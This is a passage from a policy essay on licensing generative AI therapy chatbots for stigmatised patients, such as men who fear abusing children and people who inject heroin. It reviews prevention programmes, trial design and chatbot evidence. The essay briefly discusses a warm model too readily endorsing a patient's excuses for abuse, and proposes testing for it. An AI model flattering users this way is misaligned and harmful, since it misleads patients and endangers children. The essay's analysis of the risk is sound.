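Despite its authorisations, Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and stopped filling new prescriptions, according to Citeline's *Pear Therapeutics Files For Bankruptcy, Hopes To Find Buyer For PDT Assets*. BioWorld reported that four buyers paid $6.05 million for its assets, against debts of $32 million. HLTH (2024), a health-industry events company, blames the lack of billing codes, which meant insurers did not pay for the programs. PursueCare, an online addiction clinic, acquired reSET and reSET-O in December 2023 and later relaunched them.

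Pear failed commercially, which is not evidence that its programs failed to help patients. The FDA had examined the software, and a clinic's licence would not guarantee such an examination. But product approval did not settle who would pay for the programs or who would look after patients if the company failed. Significantly, the programs ended up with an organisation that employs clinicians.

A therapy chatbot would be harder to approve in this way. Pear's programs contained prewritten lessons, so a reviewer could read them all. A generative model writes new replies for each patient. The same model might also be safe in a clinic with a counsellor on duty but unsafe in an anonymous app.

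### The AI itself

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025) propose treating clinical AI more like a doctor or nurse. They argue that the FDA's device rules work best for narrow tools from a single manufacturer. With generative AI, one company may build the model, another adapt it and a third add functions, and it is unclear which of them must answer to the regulator. They also think the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that would let AI prescribe medicines without human approval, may go too far for now.

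*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how the licence would work. An AI would sit the equivalent of national board examinations, then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow and could switch the AI off. The AI would take updated tests every year. A digital licensing board could put it on probation, require repairs, or suspend or revoke its licence. The board would also publish a record of disciplined models.

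An AI meant to help the man who fears acting on his attraction to children might be examined on several hundred written disclosures like his. It might then spend a six-month residency in a prevention clinic, where a counsellor reads every reply before it goes out. Its first licence might allow it to hear disclosures from adults (level 2) but not to give personal advice (level 3).

The journal printed a reply by its editors, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025). They call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" but think it would be difficult in practice to decide who is responsible and to find regulators with enough expertise.

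Responsibility is the more serious question. A doctor has reason to be careful because she might lose her licence, and she is still the same doctor after she passes her examination. The threat of losing a licence doesn't deter a model, and its developer may replace it overnight. Any real penalty falls on a company or a clinic. Bressman and colleagues partly accept this, because they would make the clinician and institution liable for higher-risk work and the developer liable when the AI acts more independently on lower-risk tasks.

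One clear advantage of licensing the AI is that a regulator who found a dangerous fault could order a repair to every copy at once. But a suspension would simultaneously close every service that relied on the model, including those where it had done no harm.

Some doctors would go further than Bressman. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should only support clinical decisions. But *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay from August 2026 reproduced on the website of the technology investor Khosla Ventures, argues that AI working alone is likely to do better at the thinking parts of medicine, and that doctors who oversee it might make care worse. Medical Economics reports that the essay relies on studies in which AI outperformed physicians in simulated examinations and in diagnosing complex cases.

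If the essay is right, routine human review of a therapy chatbot could waste effort or even do harm. But diagnosing a rare disease from a written case is very different from keeping a frightened man in treatment for a year, and the studies do not measure whether he harms a child. Even an AI that outperformed every therapist would need somebody to insure it, pay for it and answer complaints. The examination and the residency are good ideas that an authority can make conditions of an institution's licence.

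### What the holder should have to show

The licence should go to an institution and cover one described service. To get it, the institution should have to meet eight criteria, all of which have some precedent.

The licence should name a clinician who is accountable for the service. Canada's stricter rules of 2015 to 2017 required a site to have a responsible person in charge. The Government of Canada's *Controlled Drugs and Substances Act* (2015) also defined an alternate, who had to make sure people followed the exemption's conditions when the responsible person was away. A chat service that runs day and night is open 168 hours a week, and its clinician may work 40 of them, so it needs alternates too.

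Staff need training, but the waiver's history suggests that a short course achieves little by itself. Michigan's consultations appear to have done more. An applicant should therefore show that counsellors can reach an expert the same day when they are unsure about a conversation.

Patients also need a route to human care. The methadone clinics of the 1970s lacked wider services, and Philadelphia hospital doctors interviewed for a 2022 study gave the shortage of community treatment as one reason they did not prescribe buprenorphine. The woman who injects heroin could reach a clinician by phone, because the DEA (2026) has kept the rule that lets clinicians prescribe buprenorphine after an audio-only appointment. The man attracted to children could be referred to a therapist who works to the standards of the German prevention network. The authority should ask to see a signed agreement and current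 waiting times, since a referral to a clinic with a six-month queue helps a patient little more than a helpline number does. Pear's bankruptcy is a reason to ask for a second agreement, with a service that would take the patients if the licence holder closed.

Experience with the patients also matters. The DEA reserves its advanced registration for particular specialties because it assumes their members know the patients and the drugs. An AI licence could apply this principle more broadly by accepting ten years of running a syringe service alongside a medical qualification.

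Some developers' access programmes already require data security. A breach would be worse here than in most clinics, because it could reveal that people who have never offended are attracted to children.

A licence should also protect patients from commercial pressure to keep them talking. Dhillon and colleagues describe a warning from addiction medicine, in which Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, misrepresented the drug's risk of addiction and paid its sales staff lucrative bonuses. A chatbot company that charges a monthly subscription has a much milder form of this problem because it loses income when patients recover. The licence could ban charges by the message or month and require a fixed budget from a health service or charity. The budget should cover the whole term of the licence, because a company whose customers won't pay may fail, as Pear did.

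Licence holders should also be insured. Pear's assets sold for less than a fifth of what it owed, so a patient with a claim against a company in that position might receive very little. The policy should cover both the institution and its named clinician, and keep paying claims after the service closes. Insurers may not offer this cover at any reasonable price, in which case the government would have to provide it or accept that only large hospitals can apply.

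Finally, patients should help design the service, and so should victims' representatives when the treatment aims to prevent abuse. Canadian sites must consult a broad range of people in the community. A survivor of child sexual abuse might notice that a chatbot asks a man a great deal about his distress and nothing about the children he lives with. The authority should make applicants answer such criticisms in writing, but it should not give anyone a veto, because some people will object to any service for these patients.

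### Four applicants

Suppose four organisations apply for a licence. A university clinic wants to support men in its prevention programme between appointments. A charity with six staff runs an anonymous chat line for people worried about their sexual thoughts. A group of current and former drug users hands out sterile equipment and wants a chatbot that can answer questions at night. A start-up with 40 engineers and two part-time psychologists wants to sell a violence-prevention app to hospitals. The applicants are invented, so the table shows what an assessor might find.

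| Criterion | University clinic | Small charity | Peer-run group | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable clinician | Yes | Two days a week | No | Yes, but with little power over the product |
| Trained staff | Yes | Yes | Skilled, few certificates | Too few |
| Route to human care | Yes, with a queue | By referral | Informal contacts | Depends on the hospital |
| Experience with the patients | Yes | Yes | Yes, including personal experience | Little |
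| Data security | Yes | Needs help | Needs help | Yes |
| No pressure to prolong use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the contract |
| Insurance | Yes | Expensive | Probably not | While the money lasts |
| Patients and victims involved | Needs work | Partly | Patients run it; victims not relevant | Needs work |

The university clinic would pass most easily because it knows its patients and can meet them in person. But it would reach only men who had already come to the clinic.

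The charity reaches people earlier. It could pay a specialist company to host its data and share a duty clinician with similar charities. The authority might then start the charity at level 2 with a limit on the number of users, and raise the limit after each satisfactory review. The waiver's limits of 30, 100 and 275 patients offer a model for this. Most doctors had too few patients to reach those limits, but a chatbot can take on thousands of people in a week, so a limit would restrain it.

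The start-up should not hold the licence. Its customers are hospitals, and each hospital knows which of its patients have violent fantasies and which staff can respond. The hospital could apply for the licence instead, with the start-up as its supplier. Their contract should then give the named clinician the right to see test results, refuse an update and switch the app off. A start-up that wanted to deal directly with patients would first have to build something close to a clinic.

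On these criteria the peer-run group would fail, even though it may know more about its patients' lives than the other three.

### When the most trusted group cannot qualify

The main argument against strict criteria is that they may exclude the people patients trust most. Luderer's survey found that many addiction patients conceal their substance use for fear of worse treatment. A woman who hides her heroin use from nurses may speak freely to someone who has injected it. If only hospitals can obtain a licence, she may be offered a carefully supervised chatbot that she will not use, while the people she trusts can offer her only an ordinary one.

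But trust does not make advice correct, and personal experience of drugs is not enough to spot every dosing mistake a model makes. There seems to be no study comparing a peer-run AI service with a clinical one. So the group has a good claim to take part, but little reason to be exempt from the safety requirements.

One answer is sponsorship, in which a licensed institution takes legal responsibility for a service that somebody else runs. Canada has a version of this for overdose-prevention sites. The federal government has given each province and territory a *class exemption*, a general permission that lets them authorise these sites "under their own authority", according to an official quoted on openparliament.ca. A province that uses the exemption approves new sites and changes to them (Health Canada, 2020). Health Canada's *Subsection 56(1) class exemption in relation to urgent public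 health need sites* allows the people who work there to be employees or contractors of a community organisation, so an outreach group can staff a site without obtaining its own exemption from the minister.

Kuntz explains that under the new American telemedicine rules, nurse practitioners and physician assistants without specialty certification can still prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs if they have a practice agreement with a registered physician.

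A local hospital could hold the licence for the peer-run group and provide the named clinician, the secure computers and the insurance. The group would decide how the chatbot talks, invite people to use it and follow up with them in person. If the woman asked the chatbot about a risky combination of drugs, it could answer from material checked by the hospital's pharmacist, then offer her a call with a peer worker or a clinician.

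A sponsoring hospital might impose extra rules, as methadone programmes tend to do, until the chatbot sounded like every other hospital service. Patients might also stay away once they learned that a hospital sponsored it. The sponsorship agreement should therefore let the hospital see safety reports without users' names, and require it to give written reasons for any rule stricter than the licence and several months' notice before it withdraws.

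More basically, hospitals may not volunteer to sponsor the group. Sponsorship brings legal risk and probably no income, and the waiver showed that many clinicians will leave a permission unused when the work is unfamiliar and nobody helps them. The health authority could pay sponsors, or become one itself, as the Canadian provinces in effect have. If it became a sponsor, it would be responsible for services it also inspects, so a separate body would have to take over inspections.

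## What prevention programmes have achieved and how they were tested

An institution that applies for a licence should be able to explain why its service is likely to work. If the service is for men who fear acting on their attraction to children, the institution could cite prevention programmes ranging from a pop-up on a pornography site to more than a year of weekly group therapy. Humans wrote or spoke the words used in all of these programmes. There is fairly good evidence about who uses them, but much weaker evidence about whether they make children safer.

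### A chatbot on a pornography site

The reThink chatbot appears on the British version of Pornhub when somebody searches for a banned term. Aylo, the site's owner, keeps a list of more than 28,000 such terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*. A page warns the person that the term is associated with sexual images of children, and a small chat window offers a conversation. The Internet Watch Foundation programmed the chatbot. Clinicians and psychologists at the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that runs the Stop It Now helpline for people worried about child sexual abuse, wrote its replies, as Smith (2024) explains in *Chatbots and warning messages*. Users press buttons or type, and the software selects a prewritten answer rather than generating text.

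*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023. Users asked it for more information or for Stop It Now's services 1,656 times, roughly once in every 1,700 appearances. They clicked through to the Stop It Now website 490 times, and the helpline identified 46 people who had apparently come because of the chatbot or the warning. These rates are low, but each extra appearance costs almost nothing, and the chatbot supplied around a fifth of the new visitors to the charity's British site.

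Searches for banned terms also fell from 0.101% of all searches on the site in July 2021, when only the warning was running, to 0.080% in July 2022, after the chatbot was added. In almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, the person triggered only one. Smith concludes that a single message was enough to stop the searching in those sessions.

That reading overstates the warning's effect. A session is whatever one browser cookie records, which may be an evening or several months, and a person who returns on another device counts as new. Some banned terms are ambiguous, so some people would not have repeated the search even without a warning. Others may have gone to a different site. Comparing these sessions with similar ones from before the warning existed would help isolate its effect, but the evaluators had no data from that period.

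The chatbot's own effect is even harder to measure, because it never appeared without the warning. The best evidence comes from July 2023, when the partners switched the chatbot off for four weeks and left the warning on. Banned searches were about 9% more common than in July 2022, which suggests that the chatbot had been helping. But the partners had also rewritten the warning in May and June, so the chatbot was not the only difference between the two Julys. Once the chatbot was back on, the share of banned searches was no different from in the months before its launch, although the period after its return was short. Many regular users had presumably seen both messages several times by then. Aylo could have settled the question by showing the chatbot in a random half of the sessions that triggered a warning.

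About 80% of users stuck to the chatbot's buttons, which worked well. Scanlan and colleagues could read only 132 conversations, and the chatbot mishandled about half of those in which users typed their own words. Some users swore at it or insisted that they had done nothing wrong. One asked why they liked young girls, which gave the prevention service a valuable opening to help, but a script built around buttons is badly suited to answering that question.

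A generative model would probably do much better here. The evaluators wanted a future version to be "empathetic without being therapeutic", which is close to permission level 2. They also wanted it to transfer people straight to a human. The helpline would need longer opening hours for that, because chatbot use peaked at 10 pm and the helpline closed at 9 pm at the latest.

### Typing to a human

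The charity added a live chat to its helpline in September 2020. Gregg and colleagues compared the people who used only the chat in its first three months with 985 people who telephoned in the same months of 2018. Staff offered 120 hours of chat, and users filled all of them.

Among people worried about their own behaviour, 49% of chat users said that the police were already involved, compared with 82% of callers. Much of this gap arose because chat users were younger and had had less time to get caught. Whatever the reason, a service that men find before an arrest has a better chance of preventing the first offence, or at least the next one.

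Few people stayed long enough for anything like treatment. Of the 105 who used only the chat, 88 used it once. The researchers also read the transcripts of ten men who returned on another day to discuss their own behaviour. Almost all described themselves with contempt, and some were suicidal. Some wrote that they could not bear to hear the words spoken aloud. One man wrote in his tenth chat that the service had helped him a lot, but in his fourteenth that things kept getting worse.

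Because users were anonymous, nobody could find out whether any of them later offended. The study shows that a text service reaches people a telephone line might miss, but not that the chats protected any children.

### Self-help without a listener

Troubled Desire, a web app from the Charité hospital in Berlin, goes further by offering exercises. The user first answers 100 to 280 questions about his sexual interests and behaviour, which takes up to half an hour, and receives feedback. He can then work through lessons on subjects such as managing emotions and living with an attraction he cannot act on.

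In the first 30 months, 7,496 people started the questionnaire and 4,161 finished it, a dropout rate of 44%. Schuler, Gieseler and colleagues found in *Characteristics of the Users of Troubled Desire, a Web-Based Self-management App* (2021) that 78.9% of those who finished reported a sexual interest in children. The most common age group was 19 to 21. The authorities did not know about most of the offences users disclosed.

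Thousands of people will answer a computer's questions about this subject, but the app's server stored no internet addresses or access logs. A charity could not honestly promise the same privacy for a chatbot if the model's developer kept the conversations.

Schuler and colleagues counted users whether or not they had opened the lessons, and did not follow anyone up. A systematic review, *Web-Based Initiatives to Prevent Sexual Offense Perpetration*, found no published evidence on whether the app works. The Berlin team has since offered some users a therapeutic chat as part of a study, according to *Adolescents in the Dunkelfeld*. The results of that study could be more useful to a licensing authority than completed questionnaires.

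### A placebo trial on the dark web

The best-designed test of an online programme comes from Sweden. In *Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy on use of child sexual abuse*, Lätth, Landgren and colleagues (2022) tested Prevent It, an eight-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy for people who use abuse images. They ran the test on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their location. Participants came mainly from forums there and never gave their names.

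The course has eight modules, and a therapist helps participants through them online, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Prevent it*. The researchers randomly assigned 160 people, half to the course and half to a psychological placebo, an online programme without the treatment under test. Participants did not know which one they had. The placebo matters because people who join such a trial already want to change, and attention alone might help them. If both groups get a programme and the course group improves more, the content of the treatment is the most likely reason.

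The main measure was the time participants said they had spent viewing abuse images in the past week. It fell more in the treatment group. *A randomized controlled add-on trial of fluoxetine and cognitive behavioral therapy*, the protocol for another trial, reports that the severity of the images also fell. But *Engagement in a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses* notes that the effect on viewing time was small. That paper gives group sizes of 76 and 78, so the comparison probably left out a few of the original participants. Group sizes do not show how many people completed all eight modules, which an authority should ask about any online course.

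Self-reported viewing time is a *surrogate outcome*, a measurable substitute for the outcome that matters. It is better than most surrogates because the images are records of real abuse and viewing them is itself a crime. But it depends on honest answers, and a fall in viewing does not prove that a man is less likely to abuse a child in person.

The trial's main lesson for licensing is that a proper experiment can be run with anonymous participants, although it takes a good deal of engineering. *Features and functionality of the Iterapi platform for internet-based psychological treatments* explains that the website, including its chat and worksheets, had to work without JavaScript, a programming language that anonymous users tend to switch off for safety.

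A successor, *Prevent It 2.0/GPP* (2022), is for anyone concerned about sexual urges or behaviour involving children, which would include the man in the example. Its control group goes on a waiting list, so everyone eventually gets treatment. But people on the list know they have not been treated yet, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of expecting it to help.

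### Face-to-face treatment in Germany

The most intensive programme, Prevention Project Dunkelfeld, is also the oldest. It opened in Berlin in 2005. *Dunkelfeld*, literally "dark field", is the German term for crime that never reaches official records. From 2011 the project grew into the network Kein Täter werden, which has 13 sites and whose patients Stelzmann and colleagues interviewed.

The sites share a set of standards but not a single method, according to *Individuals under voluntary treatment with sexual interest in minors* (von Franqué, Bergner-Koether and colleagues, 2023). Therapists must have completed, or at least begun, training in psychotherapy and sex therapy. Treatment must address *dynamic risk factors*, changeable characteristics linked to offending, such as a belief that sex with adults does not harm children.

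Most people who contact a prevention programme never enter treatment. In Hamburg, 979 people made contact between 2012 and 2021, and the clinic took on 122. Some of the others were already under investigation, which disqualified them, and many needed only advice by telephone. The Bamberg site offered treatment to 120 of 384 people. Of those 120, 36 missed their second appointment and 35 left therapy early, some of them near the end.

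The first published evaluation, from 2015, compared 56 treated men with 22 on a waiting list, without random assignment. The treated men improved on several dynamic risk factors, which the programme's supporters took as evidence that it was preventing abuse. Critics, including the researchers Mokros and Banse, disputed the analysis. People in a study often improve for reasons unrelated to therapy, for instance because they sought help at their worst moment. Evidence that the therapy helped therefore required the treated men to improve more than the waiting men, which the statistics did not establish. Critics also said that the evaluation covered too few risk factors and used an inadequate method.

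The Berlin team later conceded that evidence of a treatment-specific effect was missing. In *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Beier, Nentzl and colleagues (2024) then reported a much longer follow-up, for which 56 men were interviewed an average of six years after treatment. Treatment had lasted 14 months on average, mostly in weekly groups, and 16 of the men had also taken medication to reduce sexual urges. The interviewers were not the men's former therapists.

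| Before treatment | Men | What they reported at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Had sexually abused a child | 26 | 2 had done so again (7.7%) |
| Had not | 30 | None had done so |
| Had used abuse images | 46 | 41 had used them again (89.1%) |
| Had not | 10 | 1 had started |

The first two rows are encouraging, but the group is so small that the true rate of renewed abuse could be anywhere from about 2% to 24%. The result on images is bad, although nearly half of those using images at follow-up had moved to less severe material. Attitudes that excuse the use of images also improved and stayed better. Empathy with victims and attitudes to abuse itself improved during therapy but then slipped back.

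The two men who abused again show how little a therapist may know about a patient. One had abused his daughter before treatment and abused her again during it. He later abused his girlfriend's son while taking medication that lowers testosterone. The other had hidden from the clinic that he was on probation for child sexual abuse.

### The dispute over whether treatment works

König (2025) makes the fullest case against the programme in *The German 'Dunkelfeld' Approach*. He first objects to relying on patients' self-reports. The follow-up missed almost half of the 110 eligible men, mostly because the clinic had no working contact details for them, and people who drop out of contact are known to be at greater risk. Guidelines for evaluating the treatment of sexual offenders recommend criminal records over self-reports, but researchers cannot check these records for anonymous patients.

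Beier, von Heyden and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse in the 'Dunkelfeld'*, reply that criminal records miss most offending. In a German study of people with convictions involving abuse images, 5.7% had a new conviction of that kind within six years. In the network's Hamburg and Bamberg clinics, 39% of patients with such a history told staff that they had used abuse images again. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to ignore. Self-report is clearly the better way to discover that patients are still offending, but it cannot show that they would have offended more without therapy. The programme needs a control group to show that.

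König's more serious charge is that treatment could make some patients worse. He cites a meta-analysis in which therapy aimed at reducing risk increased reoffending among low-risk offenders. This might happen, for example, if a man who has never offended spends a year in a group with men who have. The Berlin team answers that its patients are not low-risk, given what they admit to, and that specialised programmes did better than general ones in the same meta-analysis. Both points are fair, but the team accepted in its 2024 paper that it could not completely rule out harm without a control group.

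Another complaint, which König had made earlier, is that money should go first to convicted offenders, who have proved that they are dangerous. Von Franqué and colleagues tested this in 165 of the network's patients. These men were far more likely than German men in general to have abused a child or used abuse images, and 14% of those with a history of abuse reported abusing again. That is about the rate for convicted offenders, so volunteers do not seem harmless.

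A randomised trial of the Berlin therapy is under way as part of an outside evaluation by Chemnitz University of Technology. According to a document from the Bundestag, the German parliament, the evaluation was due to finish on 30 June 2026, six months after the network's funding of €5 million a year was due to run out. An AI licence should instead run at least until the authority has the results it asked for.

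### Helping the man without excusing abuse

Prevention work starts from the principle that a man is not to blame for an attraction he did not choose but is responsible for what he does. German therapists therefore help him to accept that he has the attraction and to control his behaviour.

This is harder to do well than it sounds. One man in the Berlin follow-up said he had always thought of himself as a monster, and that therapy had finally let him live by teaching him that he was neither a monster nor a perpetrator. No longer seeing himself as a monster is good for him and perhaps for children too, because despair does not help anyone control himself. But he was a perpetrator, since he had used abuse images every day before therapy and had relapsed several times since. Another man said that imagining a boy he had seen on a bus felt like abuse, while the images felt "abstract". He could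 see that this was absurd, because the children in the images were real, and a good therapist would make sure he did not forget it.

The patient's welfare and the child's safety both matter and sometimes conflict. Ten of the 56 men in the follow-up lived with children. Schuler and colleagues describe what the German clinics do when a child is in acute danger. The clinics may first bring in another adult to keep watch, or get the man to move out. If that is not enough, they consider medication to reduce his sexual impulses, and finally admission to a psychiatric hospital. German law lets therapists keep past offences confidential.

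A victim could reasonably object to that last rule. If a man tells his therapist that he abused his niece two years ago, he gets help, but the niece may get none. The programme's defenders would say that he would never have come forward without the promise, and that other children would then be in more danger. They may be right, but that doesn't help the niece, and none of the evaluations tested the claim or asked victims what they thought of the rule. A licence could at least require the service to ask about children who have already been harmed, and to press the patient to help them get support.

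König adds that anonymity, as distinct from confidentiality, makes it harder to work with social services or the police when a child is in immediate danger. He notes that all patients at a similar clinic in Zurich gave their names voluntarily. The Berlin team considers that clinic unrepresentative and thinks anonymity is essential for first contact. A sensible compromise would be to let people remain anonymous while they ask questions and decide whether to trust the service, then ask for a name before offering regular treatment.

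### What carries over to generative AI

Each of these programmes leaves a different gap in the evidence on generative AI.

| Programme | Who or what replies | Compared with | What generative AI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| reThink | A fixed script | Other months on the same site | Better answers to typed messages, but nobody could approve them all in advance |
| Live chat | Trained staff | Telephone callers | Longer hours, but no human judging the danger |
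| Troubled Desire | A questionnaire and set lessons | Nothing | Lessons that fit the user, but weaker privacy if the developer keeps data |
| Prevent It | Set modules and a therapist | A placebo programme | Cheaper support, with unknown effect |
| German network | Therapists, mostly in groups | A small waiting list, in the first study | Help between and after sessions, but no medication or fellow patients |

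The findings on demand probably apply best to AI. People will type about this subject, often late in the evening, including some who would not speak about it. The German follow-up also suggests a use for AI that the programmes have not tried. If the benefits of therapy fade once it ends, a model might preserve some of those benefits by helping former patients keep using what they learned. A clinic could test this with men its therapists already know.

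The treatment results are a poor guide to how an AI chatbot would perform, partly because the clinics chose their patients. The Hamburg clinic turned away people with acute suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or serious drug problems, as well as people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who were afraid of being attracted to children but were not. Such a person needs treatment for the obsession, and advice on managing a sexual interest he does not have could make his fear worse. A chatbot open to anyone would have users from all these groups, and if it relied on each user's own account of his problem, it would sometimes treat the wrong condition.

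A model also can't be relied on to identify the dangerous users. Von Franqué's team tried several standard risk scales on their patients. Only one predicted reoffending, and only among men who had used abuse images. When a man who later abused a child was compared with one who did not, the first man had the higher score 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For renewed use of images, the figure was 63%. Those scores drew on interviews lasting several hours, while a chatbot might have ten minutes of text.

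The greatest danger is that the model agrees too easily. A patient who says that images are abstract, or that a child took part out of curiosity, is making an excuse, though he may be polite and obviously distressed. A scripted chatbot can endorse the excuse only if somebody wrote the endorsement, but a generative model trained to be warm might do so in words nobody foresaw. Before any patient uses the service, its clinicians should write a few dozen such excuses, put each to the model several times in the middle of a longer conversation, and check that it challenges the excuse without driving the patient away.

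On this evidence, an applicant could justify a supervised pilot at level 2, with a human ready to take over. Personal advice at level 3 needs its own trial, and Prevent It is a good template. Researchers could keep its eight modules unchanged, let a model draft the therapist's messages for a random half of the participants, and have a therapist read every draft before it goes out.

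## How much evidence to require before patients use the system

A trial of a depression treatment can work with a few hundred people, because everyone who joins has symptoms and little reason to lie about them. Trials of stigmatised interventions are harder because the outcomes that matter most are rare over a few months. Few men who fear acting on their attraction to children will abuse a child in that time, and few women who inject heroin will die of an overdose. Abuse is also hidden, and a man who admits to it may go to prison.

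### How many people a trial would need

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two equal groups, one with a chatbot and one without, and count how many in each group offend within a year. If *p*₁ is the rate without the chatbot and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 reflects two conventions. Researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists (80% power). The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by luck. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a small effect takes a very large trial.

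The rates in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real group.

| Offend without the chatbot | Offend with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 902 |
| 5% | 4% | 6,735 |

A chatbot that cut the share of users who offend from 5% to 4% would be a considerable success, since there would be ten fewer offenders per 1,000 users. Proving this effect would take 13,470 people, about 110 times as many as the German network's Hamburg clinic took on in roughly a decade.

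Concealment increases the number of people a trial needs. If only half the offenders in each group admit what they did, the trial records rates of 2.5% and 2% and needs about 13,800 people per group to detect the difference.

The two groups may also differ in how much offending they conceal. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, so 5% of each group offend. In the comparison group 80% of the offenders admit it, but in the chatbot group only 60% do, perhaps because they don't want to disappoint a service they like. The trial would record offending rates of 4% in the comparison group and 3% in the chatbot group, so the chatbot would appear to have cut offending by a quarter. Recruiting more people would make this wrong result look more certain. If the chatbot instead made men more candid, the trial could make a good service look harmful.

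Even if a small pilot finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be high enough to harm many people once the service grows. If the true rate of serious events is *p*, the chance of seeing none among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A pilot with 500 users and no serious events is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, we would expect 300 serious events among 50,000 users. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed each event, which operators of an anonymous chat line cannot be sure of.

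### Measuring something easier

Most trials avoid needing such large numbers of participants by using a surrogate outcome, such as a symptom score. Every participant has a score, and even small changes in it count. The number of people needed per group is then roughly 15.7/*d*², where *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary). According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), Jun-Seok Sohn and colleagues pooled 38 trials and put the effect of chatbots on depression at *d* = 0.31. Detecting that effect takes about 163 people per group instead of thousands.

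The danger is that a system improves a surrogate measure, such as craving, without improving the real outcome, such as relapse. In *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a virtual therapist on 93 people being treated for alcohol addiction in a Chinese hospital. All received the usual treatment, and about half also had ten sessions with an animated character that spoke prewritten lines. Craving rose in both groups after they went home, but three months later it had risen about two points less in the app group on a ten-point scale, where one point is enough to matter clinically. Yet relapse rates at three months were no different. The app group had relapsed less at one month, but that result depended on what the researchers assumed about patients they could not reach.

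An authority that looked only at craving would have approved the app as a relapse treatment, but lower craving did not show that the app reduced relapse. The app may still do so, because the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Some surrogates do not rely on what patients say. *Digital health interventions for people who use methamphetamine*, a review, reports that in a six-month trial with 99 people, 19.5% of urine tests were positive for the drug in the group given chatbot-assisted therapy, compared with 29.6% in the control group. Urine tests are harder to fake than questionnaires, but people have to turn up for them. The trial lost 41% of its participants, most often because researchers lost contact with them or they went to jail, and those people may have been using the most.

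No laboratory test can show whether a man has abused a child. Researchers testing a chatbot could ask him about his viewing time, a measure Prevent It used, and about specific decisions, such as whether he turned down the babysitting he was worried about. With his consent, a partner or therapist could confirm some of his answers. For the woman, researchers could count non-fatal overdoses, which are more common than deaths, and check whether she carries naloxone. Outcomes are easier to measure in a secure hospital because staff see and record most assaults.

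### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built and trained on mental-health dialogues written or selected by experts. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls the study the first clinical trial of its kind. Michael Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

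National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that depression scores fell by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting group, on a questionnaire where a fall of five is clinically meaningful. The effects on anxiety and worries about weight were also large, with *d* above 0.8 for both. The benefits were still present at eight weeks, and only seven people withdrew.

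Depression symptoms fell by 51% in the Therabot group, the figure people often quote from the trial, but the waiting group improved over 40% as much without a chatbot. The trial had no placebo, so part of the remaining difference may come from participants expecting help. Around 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment, and about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree.

The Therabot trial's most useful figures for licensing are how often staff had to intervene. Staff read every reply after Therabot had sent it, and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so if Therabot answered each message once, roughly one reply in 2,100 needed correcting. Even at this low rate, a service with 10,000 similar users would need about 1,200 corrections, as well as about 1,400 safety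 contacts. The trial tested Therabot with staff supervision, so it is not evidence for an unsupervised chatbot.

Therabot's participants also differ from the three patients. The researchers selected people with depression, anxiety or eating problems, and measured symptoms that participants were willing to report. They did not measure whether the chatbot made participants safer for other people.

In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) describe another early randomised trial, which tested a generative version of the chatbot Woebot. It was an exploratory study of safety and users' experience, and all its authors worked for Woebot's maker.

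Broader reviews are less encouraging than the Therabot result. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten randomised trials and found a small benefit for depression and no significant benefit for anxiety. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots that select from stored replies had the most reliable effects on depression. Generative chatbots may have had a large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports a negative result for women during pregnancy and after birth.

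It is also unclear how long the benefits last, which matters because a man who is attracted to children may need help for decades. SmarterArticles cites a 2024 analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months after treatment.

### Chatbots for addiction, and whom the studies missed

Smoking cessation has the most evidence. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* cites a pooled analysis of five trials with 58,796 people, in which those offered conversational AI were 1.29 times as likely to have quit six months later. If 10% of smokers would quit anyway, about 13% would quit if offered conversational AI. The programs tested included avatars and chatbots inside group chats, so the result is weak evidence about current generative models.

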